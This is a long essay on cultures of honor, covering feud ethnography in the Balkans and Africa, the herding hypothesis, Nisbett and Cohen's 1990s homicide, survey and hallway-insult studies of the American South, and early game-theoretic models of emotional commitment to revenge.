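# Cultures of honor: how weak enforcement selects for retaliation, in human societies and among AI agents

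## Feuds, insults and stolen herds: what ethnographers found before 1990

In a culture of honor, a person's standing depends on a reputation for answering wrongs and insults, by force if needed. Anthropologists have described such cultures around the Mediterranean, in the Middle East and in Central Asia, often among herders whom no court or police could protect. In these cultures, a killing or an insult can start a feud, which is a series of retaliatory attacks between two groups, with rules about whom each side may attack and how the feud can end.

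*An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth* (2012), a press release on research into vendettas, describes a feud in northwestern Albania that began with a soccer game. A dispute broke out after the game and a player was injured. His teammates then shot a relative of the suspected attacker, and the men of the families involved no longer dared to leave their homes. The shooting did nothing for the injured player and exposed his teammates' own male relatives to retaliation. Ethnographers had recorded similar feuds, from the Balkans to East Africa, for most of the previous century.

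### Honor, dignity and enforcement

The study of honor took its modern form in the 1960s, when John Peristiany collected work on Mediterranean communities in *Honour and Shame* (1965). Later writers most often cite the definition by Julian Pitt-Rivers, one of the contributors, who described honor as a feeling, the conduct that shows it, and other people's judgment of that conduct. In *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa*, Moritz (2008) compares this with Frank Stewart's view that honor is a right to respect, not a feeling. Moritz sees no deep conflict between the two, since the feeling may simply be a person's reaction to that right.

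Another of Stewart's ideas, reflexive honor, is more useful for deciding which societies count as cultures of honor. Under reflexive honor, a man whose honor is attacked must counterattack or lose it. A fairly sharp test of a society is therefore what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. *Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor* (Uskul and Cross, 2020) describes dignity cultures, with North America and Western Europe as examples, as societies that credit each person with a worth that others cannot take away. In these societies not much happens to the man, because an insult doesn't reduce his worth and so needs no answer.

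Both terms describe groups, whereas a retaliation disposition belongs to an individual. It is a settled tendency to strike back when wronged, even when the harm of doing so outweighs any later benefit. The two often go together, but a man can be more or less ready to fight than the people around him think he should be.

External enforcement is punishment or restitution imposed by a third party with power over both sides, such as a court or a police force. Koch and Sodergren, in *Political and Psychological Correlates of Conflict Management*, sorted the ways of handling a dispute by whether a third party takes part. Adjudication, arbitration and mediation need a third party, while negotiation, coercion and avoidance don't. Their third-party class is broader than external enforcement because it includes mediators who can only persuade. Revenge falls under coercion, but a person with no court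 to turn to can also choose avoidance and stop dealing with whoever wronged him.

### The puzzle of costly revenge

Suppose a thief has taken a herder's cow and has already sold or eaten it. If the herder goes after him, the herder may be wounded or killed, the thief's brothers may attack his family, and he will not get the cow back. As Linquist (2015) describes in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, a victim in a lawless society often loses less by tolerating an occasional theft than by retaliating, but tolerating it encourages more thefts.

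The natural answer is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose from it. The herder announces that he will hunt down anyone who steals his animals. But a thief who thinks ahead will expect the herder to stay home once the cow is gone, so the threat is not credible. A credible threat is one that the other side believes its maker will carry out.

Game theorists formalize the thief's reasoning with subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be in that player's interest at every point in the game, including points the plan was meant to prevent. They apply it by working backward from the end. At the last step, the herder has already been robbed and fighting would leave him worse off, so he doesn't fight. The thief foresees this and steals. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the herder's plan to take revenge, even though the plan would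 have prevented the theft if the thief had believed it.

Avenging one stolen cow can protect the herder's other cows, and most later theory builds on this idea. But the protection depends on someone hearing of the revenge, remembering who took it, and inferring that the same man would do it again. The avenger also bears the burden of punishing the thief alone, while everyone in the district benefits from having one fewer thief. *Farmers, herders, and fishers*, by Figueredo, Tal and colleagues, traces this problem to the biologist Robert Trivers. By this reasoning, neighbors who never take revenge do better than those who do.

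The costs and benefits of retaliation change if thieves can tell their victims apart. A reputation for retaliation is what others believe about how likely someone is to strike back. It protects the one man or family that has it, because thieves go to somebody else's herd instead. The economist Robert Frank added that a man who plainly cannot control his anger does not need to convince anyone that revenge would benefit him. Theorists have since built models on similar ideas.

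### How a feud runs

Ethnographers mostly started from feuds that people told them about or that they found in archives, rather than from the calculating herder. These feuds turned out to involve a lot of procedure. The clearest short account of how feuds work is *Feud*, an encyclopedia article that the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil wrote in the 1960s.

A feud begins with an offence, which can be anything from a beating to a killing. Pospisil calls an exchange a feud only if it includes at least an injury, revenge and counter-revenge. If the other side accepts the first revenge as final, he calls it self-redress. Some peoples, such as the Gilyak of the Russian Far East, required clan vengeance for every killing, whether or not it was intended.

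Feuds differ most from modern criminal law in who is held liable. The victim's whole group counts as injured, and any member of the offender's group can be killed for what one of them did. The group is usually made up of kin. According to William Ian Miller's list of the marks of a feud, drawn from medieval Iceland and reproduced in First Things' *Art of the Feud*, it can also include neighbors, household members and clients, who gather occasionally for limited purposes instead of mobilizing like an army. The duty to avenge also depends on group membership. Among the Gilyak, the dead person's closest clansman had to kill the killer or at least someone from the killer's side.

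Christopher Boehm's *Blood Revenge* (1984) is the standard study of how such a system worked in one place. Boehm did fieldwork among the Montenegrins from 1964 to 1966 and archival research before and after. Otterbein reads the book as a search for variables that would apply to any feuding society. Montenegrins were organized through the male line into households, clans and tribes, and sons stayed near their fathers when they married. This kept brothers and male cousins near each other for life, which a family needs if it has to both threaten revenge and survive it. Otterbein cautions against generalizing too far from Montenegro. In the other feuding societies Otterbein knew, localized lineages usually did more of the feuding than households or clans did.

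People outside the two groups approve of revenge only if it matches the injury, and some peoples defined the match closely. Siegfried Nadel reported, in an account Pospisil retells, that avengers among the Nuba of Sudan had to kill a man for a man and a woman for a woman, of about the same age as the first victim. If they exceeded this, their group owed the injured clan a person, whom the clan adopted. Most other peoples settled the excess with a payment, known as blood money. In Boehm's account, Montenegrin arbitrators closing a feud counted the dead and wounded on each side and set a payment for the difference.

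Violence in a feud comes in bursts separated by long quiet intervals, some of which custom turned into formal truces. In northern Albania the family of the dead could grant a *besa*, a pledge that let the killer and his relatives move about safely for a fixed time. A lasting settlement required go-betweens, who might be chiefs, councils, or men whose only power was their standing. Pospisil observes that feuds lasted longer and were harder to end when political control over both groups was weaker. In the Western Balkans, feuds could be ended through the *umir*, or peace settlement. Stanimirović and Divac (2025), in *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries*, argue that the culture of honor shaped this settlement as much as it shaped the killing.

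The code that obliges a man to kill also specifies whom he must leave alone, how many deaths are enough and on what terms he can stop. In the Albanian soccer case only the men stayed indoors, which suggests that the women were not targets. In his own fieldwork among the Kapauku of New Guinea, Pospisil found that people fighting inside a political confederacy usually used sticks, killed nobody and left houses, pigs and gardens alone, whereas fighting between confederacies involved slaughter, arson and rape. Feuds take place between groups that expect to go on living near each other. Edward Evans-Pritchard reported that among the Nuer of southern Sudan, a tribe tended to split in two when a feud went unsettled for so long that people gave up hope of ending it.

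Anthropologists disagreed about whether feuding helped keep order. Max Gluckman claimed that it tends to unite the wider community, because it creates a need for go-betweens whom both sides respect. The title of Jacob Black-Michaud's *Cohesive Force* (1975), a comparative book on the feud in the Mediterranean and the Middle East, reflects the same idea. Others doubted that feuding deserved credit for order when it so often failed to stop the killing. Paul Bohannan called the feud "a faulty jural mechanism", and Pospisil went further, treating it as the opposite of law because the fighters ignore or defy any authority over both sides.

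Cases alone could not settle the argument, because ethnographers wrote much more about feuds than about insults that led to no retaliation. Roger Gould later used court records from Corsica, an island famous for vendettas, to work out how often a murder led to revenge. He found that it rarely did, and that when it did, several people had typically carried out the original attack together. Broadstreet's *Revenge*, an essay on this literature, takes the rarity as a sign that revenge served to keep order. That reading is plausible, since an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, but a norm that people mostly ignored would also produce few revenge killings. Gould's finding about group attacks is better evidence, because it suggests that Corsicans chose when to retaliate rather than simply obeying a custom.

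### Wealth that can walk away

None of this explains why honor codes are stronger in some places than in others. Ethnographers attributed the difference to herding, and their argument has a few separate steps.

Animals can be led away, so a thief can take a family's whole livelihood in one night, which is impossible with a field. Herders also tend to live on land too dry or too steep for crops, where each family needs a lot of space. Settlements are therefore far apart, there are few neighbors to notice a theft, and what police there are have too much ground to cover, as Uskul and Cross point out. The poor land also gives people a motive to steal, because a household that has lost its animals to drought can restock by raiding.

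When a herder in this position is away from his animals, only his reputation can protect them. An insult is an easy way to find out whether a man will fight, and anyone who sees him ignore one learns that his herd may be easy to steal. The usual example is John Campbell's study of the Sarakatsani, mountain shepherds in Greece. Each herder had to answer insults with violence to show that he was able and ready to defend his flock. Farmers face nearly the reverse incentives. They stay in one place and need each other for defense and for the harvest, so a quarrelsome farmer loses help that he cannot do without. In the 1990s Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen applied this argument to the American South.

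### Herders and farmers in the same tribe

The first systematic test came from Walter Goldschmidt's "Culture and Ecology in East Africa" project in the 1960s. Herding and farming peoples also differ in language, religion, ancestry and much else, so Goldschmidt's team chose four peoples, the Pokot, Sebei, Hehe and Kamba, that each had both herding and farming communities. Comparing neighboring communities within one people holds most of the other differences fixed.

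Goldschmidt expected the environment to shape how people made a living, which would in turn shape their institutions and then their personalities. Herders would need to act independently, take risks, control themselves in danger and endure pain. Robert Edgerton did the psychological work. He interviewed about sixty herders and sixty farmers of both sexes in each tribe, roughly 480 people in all, using open-ended questions and projective tests.

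Herders in all four tribes resembled the farmers of their own tribe more than they resembled herders elsewhere, so tribe was a better guide to personality than livelihood. Within each tribe, however, herders were consistently more open with their emotions, more direct with other people and more independent than farmers, and they valued bravery and self-control more. Edgerton, in *"Cultural" vs. "Ecological" Factors in the Expression of Values*, took this as confirmation that some values and traits result from the different economic lives of the two groups.

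Herders favored direct aggression and farmers indirect aggression, a contrast that Figueredo and colleagues consider the most important for the theory of honor. This makes sense if aggression is meant to deter, because an attacker gains no reputation from harm that nobody can trace to him.

But the study has real weaknesses as evidence for a culture of honor. Edgerton did not set out to measure honor and did not use the phrase. Some of the instruments, especially the Rorschach inkblot test, now look unreliable, although Figueredo and colleagues think the overall findings hold because they rest on many measures. Men and women also gave similar answers except on questions about relations between the sexes, which is hard to explain if the trait exists because men have to look dangerous to other men.

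The biggest gap concerns the mechanism. Herders live with the risk of raids, but they also spend their days controlling large animals and making decisions alone, and as Moritz notes, Edgerton's design could not separate the effects of raiding from those of the work. Charlene Bolton and colleagues tried to in 1976 with eighteen children aged five to seven in two villages in the Peruvian Andes. All came from families that both farmed and herded, but nine of the children mostly did farm chores and nine mostly minded animals. The young herders already showed the personality differences that Edgerton had found in adults. Sheep and llamas are docile, so Bolton and colleagues attributed the difference to the hours the children spent alone, away from adults. Eighteen children are far too few to settle the question, but if the explanation is right, some of the boldness of herders would develop even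 without the threat of theft.

### One hundred and ninety-two societies

Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton gave up depth for breadth. They compared 192 societies, looking for kin group vengeance, in which a victim's relatives take revenge on the offender or the offender's relatives. According to Broadstreet, they found it in 90 percent of the societies, and found a strong correlation between blood revenge and the absence of institutionalized justice.

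The correlation supports the argument's claim about enforcement, but the 90 percent figure weakens its claim about herds. Herders make up far less than nine-tenths of the world's societies, so many farmers and foragers must have avenged their kin too. The figure also leaves only about nineteen societies without the practice, which is a small comparison group. As in every comparison of this type, the societies are often each other's neighbors or descendants, and the data are coded from what ethnographers happened to write down. A rule that relatives should take revenge and a habit of taking it can look identical in such a record, though Gould's Corsicans show how much the two can differ.

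Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, studied ethnographic texts from 60 largely nonindustrial societies. They counted a form of punishment as present only if at least two passages documented it and two coders independently agreed on each passage. Under that rule, punishment on behalf of kin appeared in only 39 percent of the societies that had any third-party punishment. Much of the difference from Ericksen and Horton's figure is probably due to the strict rule, since a common practice may not turn up twice in a sample of texts. The two studies mostly agree on the direction of the relationship. Garfield and colleagues found that victims retaliated in person less often in societies with more specialized work and more political integration, and that people punished on behalf of kin more often where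 kinship organized more of life.

### Stealable wealth, absent enforcement, and thieves who know their victims

The classic herding argument does not distinguish between three conditions that happened to occur together in the Greek mountains: wealth that is easy to steal, no outside authority to punish the thief, and a community small enough for everyone to know who fights back. In other cases, only some of these conditions are present.

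Wealth other than livestock can also be easy to steal. Figueredo and colleagues argue that fishing communities face a problem similar to that of herders, because fish move and nobody can watch a whole fishing ground. Herding does not always produce a culture of honor, since the reindeer-herding Saami of northern Europe do not raise their children in one. Some residents of inner-city Philadelphia do, although they own no herds.

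Lack of enforcement is older than herding and much more widespread. According to *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, the largest political unit in half of all societies was the band or the village when outsiders first described them. *Retaliatory Violence in Human Prehistory* traces lethal retaliation back to mobile hunting bands that had no strong peacemakers, and attributes the elaborate rules of feuding to tribal farmers rather than herders. But societies without a state can still have enforcement. Garfield and colleagues found punishment by third parties in 94 percent of the societies they studied, mostly on behalf of the community. Among the Turkana of Kenya, a council of elders banishes members who steal livestock from their own section of the tribe, which gives herders some protection from their neighbors without help from the national government.

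A herder's reputation for retaliation deters a thief only if the thief knows whom he is robbing. Writers leave out this condition more often than any other, and it is the center of Moritz's criticism of the herding argument. A personal reputation can deter a neighbor but not raiders from another people, who have never heard of the owner, and in most African herding societies outsiders are the main danger. The worst threat to the Turkana is Pokot raiding parties, and the defense against them is collective, so deterrence depends on whether the Turkana as a group are known to be dangerous. Moritz generalizes the point with a distinction from Philip Salzman. Tribal herders, who still largely govern themselves, organize a common defense. Peasant herders, whom a state has absorbed without protecting, have to rely on their own vengeance, and Moritz expects a culture of honor among peasant herders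 such as the Sarakatsani.

Moritz's fieldwork among the FulBe Mare'en, cattle herders in northern Cameroon, shows that the thief's identity can matter a great deal even within a single people.

| Who takes the cattle | What the herders do |
|---|---|
| Musgum fishermen, in deadly raids | Fight them |
| Heavily armed robbers, by extortion | Flee if possible |
| Former Tupuri employees | Catch them and take them to the police |
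| Other FulBe, from a family's subsistence herd | Apply social sanctions |
| Other FulBe, from an absentee owner's herd | Tolerate it |

The FulBe herders reserve violence for the Musgum, although under the reputation argument it should be most useful against other FulBe, who will remember it and talk about it.

Researchers disagree about whether the FulBe have a culture of honor. Paul Eguchi reported in 1974 that a third of the prisoners in Maroua, a provincial capital in northern Cameroon, were there for stabbing to death someone who had insulted their mother. Moritz, working with FulBe herders in the same province, found no code requiring such a response. Among these herders, a man lost honor by losing his temper, and his cattle were the only thing he had to defend fiercely and at once. Linquist opens with Eguchi's prisoners as an example of honor culture, but takes the passage from Moritz,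 who had quoted it to dispute it.

Large comparisons can miss this distinction. A researcher who records only that a people herds and that the state is weak will put the Sarakatsani and the Turkana in the same category. But a Sarakatsani shepherd answers insults to protect his own flock, while a Turkana herder relies on his elders at home and on his whole people's reputation among outsiders.

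## The American South: homicide records and insult experiments of the 1990s

The white South that historians describe was closer to the Sarakatsani than to the Turkana. A man answered insults himself, in front of neighbors who would remember whether he had. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) quotes a North Carolina proverb that every man should be "sheriff on his own hearth". In the early 1990s Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed that this attitude came from herding and still explained why white southerners killed each other more often than white northerners did. Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who began as his research assistant, spent the decade testing the idea with homicide records, opinion polls, letters to employers and staged insults.

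### Five claims in a chain

The hypothesis consists of five claims. First, herders settled the southern backcountry. Second, sheriffs and courts there were too weak to protect their animals. Third, a man with a reputation for retaliation therefore kept more of what he owned, and norms demanding retaliation took hold. Fourth, the norms survived after the herds had dwindled and the courts had arrived. Fifth, the norms still lead men to kill over insults. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, the South might have honor norms that did not come from herding, or it might have such norms but have more killings because of poverty.

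The herders in this account are mainly the Scots-Irish, Protestants from lowland Scotland who moved to Ulster, in the north of Ireland, from about 1615. They included border reivers, families that raided cattle along the frontier between England and Scotland. Grosjean (2010), in *A History of Violence*, reports that over 200,000 Ulster Scots left for America between 1717 and 1775, after English laws had banned imports of Irish cattle and restricted the wool trade. Other settlers already owned the coastal land or had made it too expensive, so the newcomers followed a wagon road south along the Appalachians, into hills that were often better for livestock than for crops.

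In Gilbert's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, an article in a University of Michigan newspaper, Nisbett gives an early version of the theory in which seventeenth-century English cavaliers brought knightly honor to the South and herders reinforced it a century later. This is awkward for a theory about herding, because cavaliers didn't learn to resent insults by guarding cattle. If they brought honor to the South, the region could have become violent without herders. The historical account in the 1996 article mentions only the herders.

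Linquist divides the hypothesis into the claim that the environment shapes a group's norms and the claim that those norms shape how individuals react to an insult. Most of the evidence from the 1990s concerns the second claim.

### Killings in arguments, killings in robberies

Nisbett started by comparing the rates at which white men killed in 101 mostly white towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people. After he accounted for poverty, killings among acquaintances were three times as common in the southern towns as in the northern ones, according to Gilbert. In towns of 50,000 to 200,000 people, they were twice as common. In big cities the gap disappeared, according to the magazine Reason. It was widest in the countryside. Nisbett and a colleague, Andrew Reaves, found that white homicide rates in southern rural counties were more than four times those of counties in New England, the Middle Atlantic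 and the Midwest, according to Washington Monthly.

A theory about reputation predicts roughly this pattern, because a man who backs down in a small town will deal with the witnesses for years, while in a large city he may never meet them again.

According to Cohen's (1998) summary of the records in *Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence*, white homicide rates are higher in the South and West than in the North only for killings that grow out of arguments. Killings during a robbery or burglary are no more common there. This is probably the best homicide evidence for the theory, because if southerners were simply more lawless, or southern police were worse at preventing violence, southern robbers should kill more people too.

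It doesn't rule out guns as an explanation, though. In Gilbert's account, Southerners were twice as likely to say they carried one. Carrying a gun makes an argument much more dangerous, whereas a robber who wants a gun will bring one in any region. A defender of the theory can reply that men carry guns because they expect to have to defend themselves, which would make the guns part of the culture, but homicide counts can't show whether that is true.

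Cohen adds that the regional gap exists only among whites, since Black homicide rates are about the same in the North and the South. Heat and state laws can't easily explain this gap, because Black and white southerners live with the same of both. But many Black northerners descended from people who had left the South within the previous few generations. If families keep habits of violence when they move, that could also explain why Black rates are similar in both regions, which weakens the comparison.

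*Revisiting the southern culture of violence* (Lee, Bankston and colleagues, 2007) found that rural counties with more southern-born whites had more argument-related killings by whites. This was equally true outside the South, where the southern-born residents had moved in from elsewhere and southern weather and courts can't explain the killings. The study used county totals, however, so it can't show that the southern-born residents did the killing.

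### Heat, poverty and slavery

Before Nisbett, the usual explanations for southern violence were heat, poverty and the legacy of slavery. Nisbett told Gilbert that none of the three was significant, but he was more careful in his own article, *Violence and U.S. Regional Culture* (Nisbett, 1993). There he cites solid evidence against heat and good evidence against slavery, but argues only that poverty doesn't completely explain the regional gap in homicide, because being southern still predicts homicide after controlling for poverty.

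This result is weaker than it may seem, because a statistical control for poverty accounts only for the poverty that the data measure. If poor southern towns had been poor for longer than poor northern towns, or in ways that income figures miss, some of the effect of poverty would look like an effect of being southern. Reason's account also acknowledges that poverty could be one of the causes.

The argument against slavery as a cause of white southern violence has held up less well. Baller, Messner and Zevenbergen (2009), in *The heritage of herding and Southern homicide*, studied 497 counties and county clusters in twelve southern states. White men committed more homicides in recent times where slavery had been more extensive in 1850, even when the model also included herding. So slavery may well be part of the explanation, alongside whatever herding contributed.

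### Herding country and farming country

The North and the South differ in so many ways that a gap between them is weak evidence about the effects of herding. Linquist criticizes the whole literature on similar grounds, because the candidate causes tend to occur together. A better test compares places within the South, much as Edgerton made comparisons within each East African tribe. Nisbett and Reaves compared places where the terrain and climate suited herding with places where they suited farming. Homicide was higher in the herding areas, and the 1993 article reports especially high rates in rural counties and small towns whose farm economy was tied to animals.

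This comparison drew the most serious criticism of the decade. Chu, Loftin and Rivera (2000) reexamined it in *Herding and Homicide*. Grosjean summarizes their objections and those of a later critic as two main problems. The measure of how suitable land was for herding put places with very different terrain and climate in the same category, and it was doubtful that the result would survive proper controls for social and economic conditions.

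The first problem is serious because, besides affecting livestock, slope and rainfall helped determine where planters could grow cotton, how close together people lived and how rich a county became. A variable built from slope and rainfall could reflect any of these.

Baller and colleagues got around this by using counts from 1850 instead of judging the land. They used the share of churches that were Presbyterian as a sign of Scots-Irish settlement, and cattle and pigs per person as a measure of herding. In places that had many animals, a higher share of Presbyterian churches went with more argument-related killings by white men in recent times. Places that had depended more on crops had fewer such killings. Grosjean, using early census counts of settlers, also found that Scots-Irish settlement and herding mattered in combination. These results answer much of the criticism of the land measure,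 but they came roughly a decade after Nisbett and Cohen's work, in which the link between herding and homicide was the weakest statistical finding.

### Close-knit communities

Cohen predicted that stable communities and intact families would increase violence in the South and West, although sociologists usually expect them to reduce it. If people there approve of answering an insult with force, a community that passes on its values well should produce more of that violence.

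Cohen took argument-related killings by non-Hispanic white men aged 15 to 39 from FBI records for 1980 to 1983. He divided about 3,100 counties by how many residents had stayed in the same house or county for five years. In the South and West, the more stable counties had more of these killings. In the North they had slightly fewer, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Counties with more traditional families showed the same regional contrast.

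Rivera, Chu and Loftin (2002), in *Do Strong Communities Increase Homicide?*, reanalyzed the data and found that a few counties with extreme values produced the result. County homicide rates are prone to this problem. In a county with 500 white men in the relevant age range, one killing produces a rate of 200 per 100,000, and a handful of such counties can change the slope of a national regression line.

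Cohen's finding probably shouldn't count as evidence after this. Rivera and colleagues concluded more broadly that the data don't support tying regional homicide patterns to a culture of honor at all. That goes too far if they meant it to cover the other homicide evidence, because a few odd counties in one analysis don't explain why small southern towns have more killings in arguments but not in robberies.

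### What southerners told pollsters

Nisbett and Cohen also examined national surveys of attitudes toward violence. Southerners were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult or to protect home and family, but not in general. They were no more likely, for example, to think that police should be able to beat suspects. In Gilbert's figures, 36 percent of southerners and 18 percent of northerners agreed that a man could kill to defend his home, and 80 percent of southerners and 67 percent of northerners agreed that he could kill to defend his family. Southerners were also twice as likely to approve of hitting a drunk who bumps into a man and his wife. White southern men were more likely than northern men to call someone "not much of a man" if he failed to fight after a challenge.

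These answers match the homicide pattern well, since approval and killings both rise only where honor or protection is at stake. But the gap between the regions is modest on the question about family, where large majorities in both agreed. Approving of a punch is also very different from throwing one, so Nisbett and Cohen moved to the laboratory.

### The bump in the hallway

Cohen, Nisbett, Brian Bowdle and Norbert Schwarz ran three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted a student as southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years. On average, the southerners in each experiment had spent at least 80 percent of their lives there. Each time, the experimenter sent the student down a narrow hallway to drop off a questionnaire. A man secretly working for the researchers bumped the student with his shoulder, called him an "asshole", and disappeared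 through a door. Students in the control group took the same walk, but nobody bothered them.

The first experiment had 83 students, 42 northern and 41 southern. Two observers, who were pretending to do homework and didn't know where the students came from, rated each student's reaction to the bump. Sixty-five percent of the northerners looked more amused than angry, compared with 15 percent of the southerners. Afterward the students completed a story in which a man named Larry keeps making passes at another man's fiancée and finally tries to kiss her. Fifteen of 20 insulted southerners wrote an ending in which the fiancé attacked or threatened Larry, compared with 4 of 20 in the control group. The insult slightly reduced violent endings among northerners.

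The second experiment, with 111 northerners and 62 southerners, measured cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which often rises before and after contests for dominance. The researchers collected the students' saliva before the bump and twice after it, telling them it was to track their blood sugar.

The third experiment, with 88 northerners and 60 southerners, measured behavior. A few seconds after the bump, a second man walked down the middle of the hallway toward the student. He was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, and tables along the walls left room for only one person to pass. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken that teenagers play in cars. The large man judged how close the student came to him before the student stepped aside. He knew whom his colleague had just insulted but not who was southern, and he couldn't hear an accent because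 the students were chewing gum and had been told not to talk. Later each student shook hands with a smaller man, who rated how domineering the student seemed.

| Measure | Southern, insulted | Southern, control | Northern, insulted | Northern, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ending to the story | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
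| Distance at which the student gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |
| Rated dominance (higher is more domineering) | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The hallway walk gave the clearest result. Southerners in the control group stepped aside nine feet from the man, earlier than anyone else, while insulted southerners waited until they were about three feet away. Much of this difference comes from how polite unprovoked southerners were, since insulted southerners came only 22 inches closer than insulted northerners.

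Students also guessed what the man who shook their hand thought of them. Southerners who had been insulted in front of him expected him to rate them as less manly, courageous and tough. They didn't expect lower ratings on traits unrelated to masculinity, and they didn't rate themselves lower. This is close to what a theory of reputation should predict, since the damage they perceived was to someone else's opinion of them.

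### How solid the experiments are

The article reports many null results along with its positive ones. The insult didn't affect how students completed ambiguous words or read emotions in photographs of faces. It didn't make southerners volunteer for stronger electric shocks to look tough (nobody actually received a shock), and it didn't change their answers to questionnaires about push-ups, drinking and fast driving. In most respects it also made no difference whether anyone had witnessed the insult, which is strange for a theory about reputation. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never see again.

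Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook Audit*, a 2019 blog post, compares the original article with a textbook that Nisbett coauthored. The textbook describes four neat results, but the audit finds clear statistical support only for the hallway walk. The result for southerners' anger in the first experiment missed even the loosest conventional threshold for significance, with a p-value between .10 and .15. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there is no real effect.) The next two experiments gave weak and inconsistent results for emotion. Cohen and colleagues had reported these problems and called the emotion finding tentative, so this part of the criticism applies more to the textbook than to the article.

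The hormone results are a bigger problem. Both had p-values just under .03, but the test was whether insulted southerners differed from the average of the other three groups. For cortisol, it compared their 79 percent rise with an average rise of 38 percent among everyone else. The test doesn't require insulted southerners to differ from uninsulted southerners, which is the comparison most readers probably have in mind. Based on the averages and spreads in the article, that difference is roughly one standard error for cortisol and 1.4 for testosterone, and researchers normally look for about two. The hormone data are compatible with the theory but would be unconvincing without the other evidence.

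The audit also argues that Cohen and colleagues read too much into the contrast between measures that showed an effect and measures that did not, without testing whether the two differed. This is only partly right, because they did compare the violent story with a neutral story, and masculine traits with other traits, and found both differences significant. They ran no such test for the electric shocks or the questionnaires, so their suggestion that those tasks were too artificial to show an effect remains a guess.

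Some of the results may also be due to chance, because the researchers measured so many things. The article's appendix lists 27 measures. Seven came out as predicted at the usual 5 percent threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. This comparison isn't a proper test, because the measures aren't independent and researchers who can choose among analyses get more false positives than the threshold suggests. Still, seven seems too many for luck alone, especially since the hallway walk result was so strong.

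The southern students may also have reacted more strongly because they were a minority at Michigan, rather than because they were southern. Cohen and colleagues admit that their data can't rule this out, but point out that it can't explain the surveys or the homicide records. They also admit that the bump may have shocked southerners more because they came from a politer region. In that case, southerners might have the same rules as northerners about answering an insult, but have seen this one as worse.

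The sample may also have made the regional difference look smaller than it is. The students came from well-off families, and the southerners among them had chosen to leave the South. To find enough southerners, the researchers also counted students from states such as Missouri and Nevada, and in the third experiment Kansas and Colorado.

A direct replication would settle most of this. Cohen and colleagues called for one at a southern university, with northerners in the minority, but as of 2019 the audit's author knew of no attempt to repeat the experiments. In later work, Cohen and others found that southern students were at first more polite than northerners to a persistently annoying person, but became more openly angry as the annoyance continued. This gives the theory some support, but it comes from the same research group and a different situation.

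### Letters from a killer

Nisbett and Cohen suspected that even if herding no longer supports honor norms, ordinary institutions help sustain them by treating killings over honor leniently. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* (1997), they sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant who admitted to killing someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies were more likely than northern ones to send an understanding and cooperative reply.

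In a companion experiment, researchers sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to someone's family and asked them to write a story about it. Papers in the South and West wrote about the attacker with more sympathy than papers elsewhere did.

The letter experiment has one great advantage over the hallway experiment, because the employers were running businesses and didn't know they were in a study. But according to the audit, some of the regional differences in their replies were not statistically significant, including one with a p-value of .06. Nisbett's own summary also slightly overstates the result. The University of Michigan's *Psychologist discusses cultures of honor, traditions of violence* (1997) quotes him as saying that southern employers are more willing to hire applicants like the one in the letter. The experiment measured how employers answered a letter,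 and sending a kind reply is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone.

### The links that nobody tested

The evidence of the 1990s is strongest for the link between honor norms and violence. White southerners killed more often in arguments but not in robberies, and they approved of violence in roughly the same situations. In at least one good experiment, southern students became much more confrontational after an insult. None of the students hit anyone, and refusing to give way in a hallway is very different from killing a man in a bar. But several independent methods, which don't share the same flaws, supported the claim that honor norms contributed to southern violence in the 1990s.

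The claim that these norms had survived from the frontier rested on much less evidence. According to *Honor, Class, and White Southern Violence*, historians generally accept that the nineteenth-century South had a culture of honor, and the surveys found something similar a century later, but there is little evidence from the years between. In 1934 the sociologist H. C. Brearley observed that juries in much of the South would not convict a killer who had been insulted and had given his victim a warning and a chance to apologize. Cohen and colleagues suggest that fear of looking weak in front of other southerners kept the norms going. Their third experiment partly supports this, since publicly insulted southerners expected a witness to think less of them, but it didn't test whether southern witnesses actually do.

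Nisbett and Cohen relied on historians for the settlement of the backcountry and the weakness of its courts. They had no southern evidence that retaliation benefited those who practiced it. Testing that claim would mean finding out whether backcountry men with a fierce reputation lost fewer animals than their milder neighbors, and whether what they saved was worth the injuries and the enemies. Nisbett and Cohen took the claim from ethnographies of herders elsewhere, even though Moritz's work on the FulBe shows that a herder's best response to theft depends heavily on who the thief is.

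## How a taste for revenge can survive selection: models from 1987 to 2004

It is hard to tell from homicide records or staged insults whether revenge benefits the people who take it. From the late 1980s, economists, anthropologists and biologists used models instead, setting out what each side loses through thefts, fights and reputations and working out which dispositions would spread. Selection here means any process that makes a disposition more common because the people who have it survive, earn more or attract imitators. It can work through genes or through imitation, as when boys copy the most successful herder in the valley.

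The models start from the herder whose cow is already gone and whose threats a thief has no reason to believe.

### Anger that does not stop to calculate

The economist Jack Hirshleifer offered a solution in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Suppose that a theft makes the herder so angry that he would rather hurt the thief than stay safe. He will then want to fight even though the cow is gone, so his threat satisfies subgame perfection. A thief who understands the herder's temper will foresee this and leave the cow alone, and the herder never has to fight. The anger has to be beyond the herder's control, because if he could calm down and reconsider after the theft, he would stay home.

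Robert Frank made a similar argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), with more attention to how the thief learns of the victim's temper. A temper can deter a thief only if the thief knows about it, so Frank stressed signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as a flushed face.

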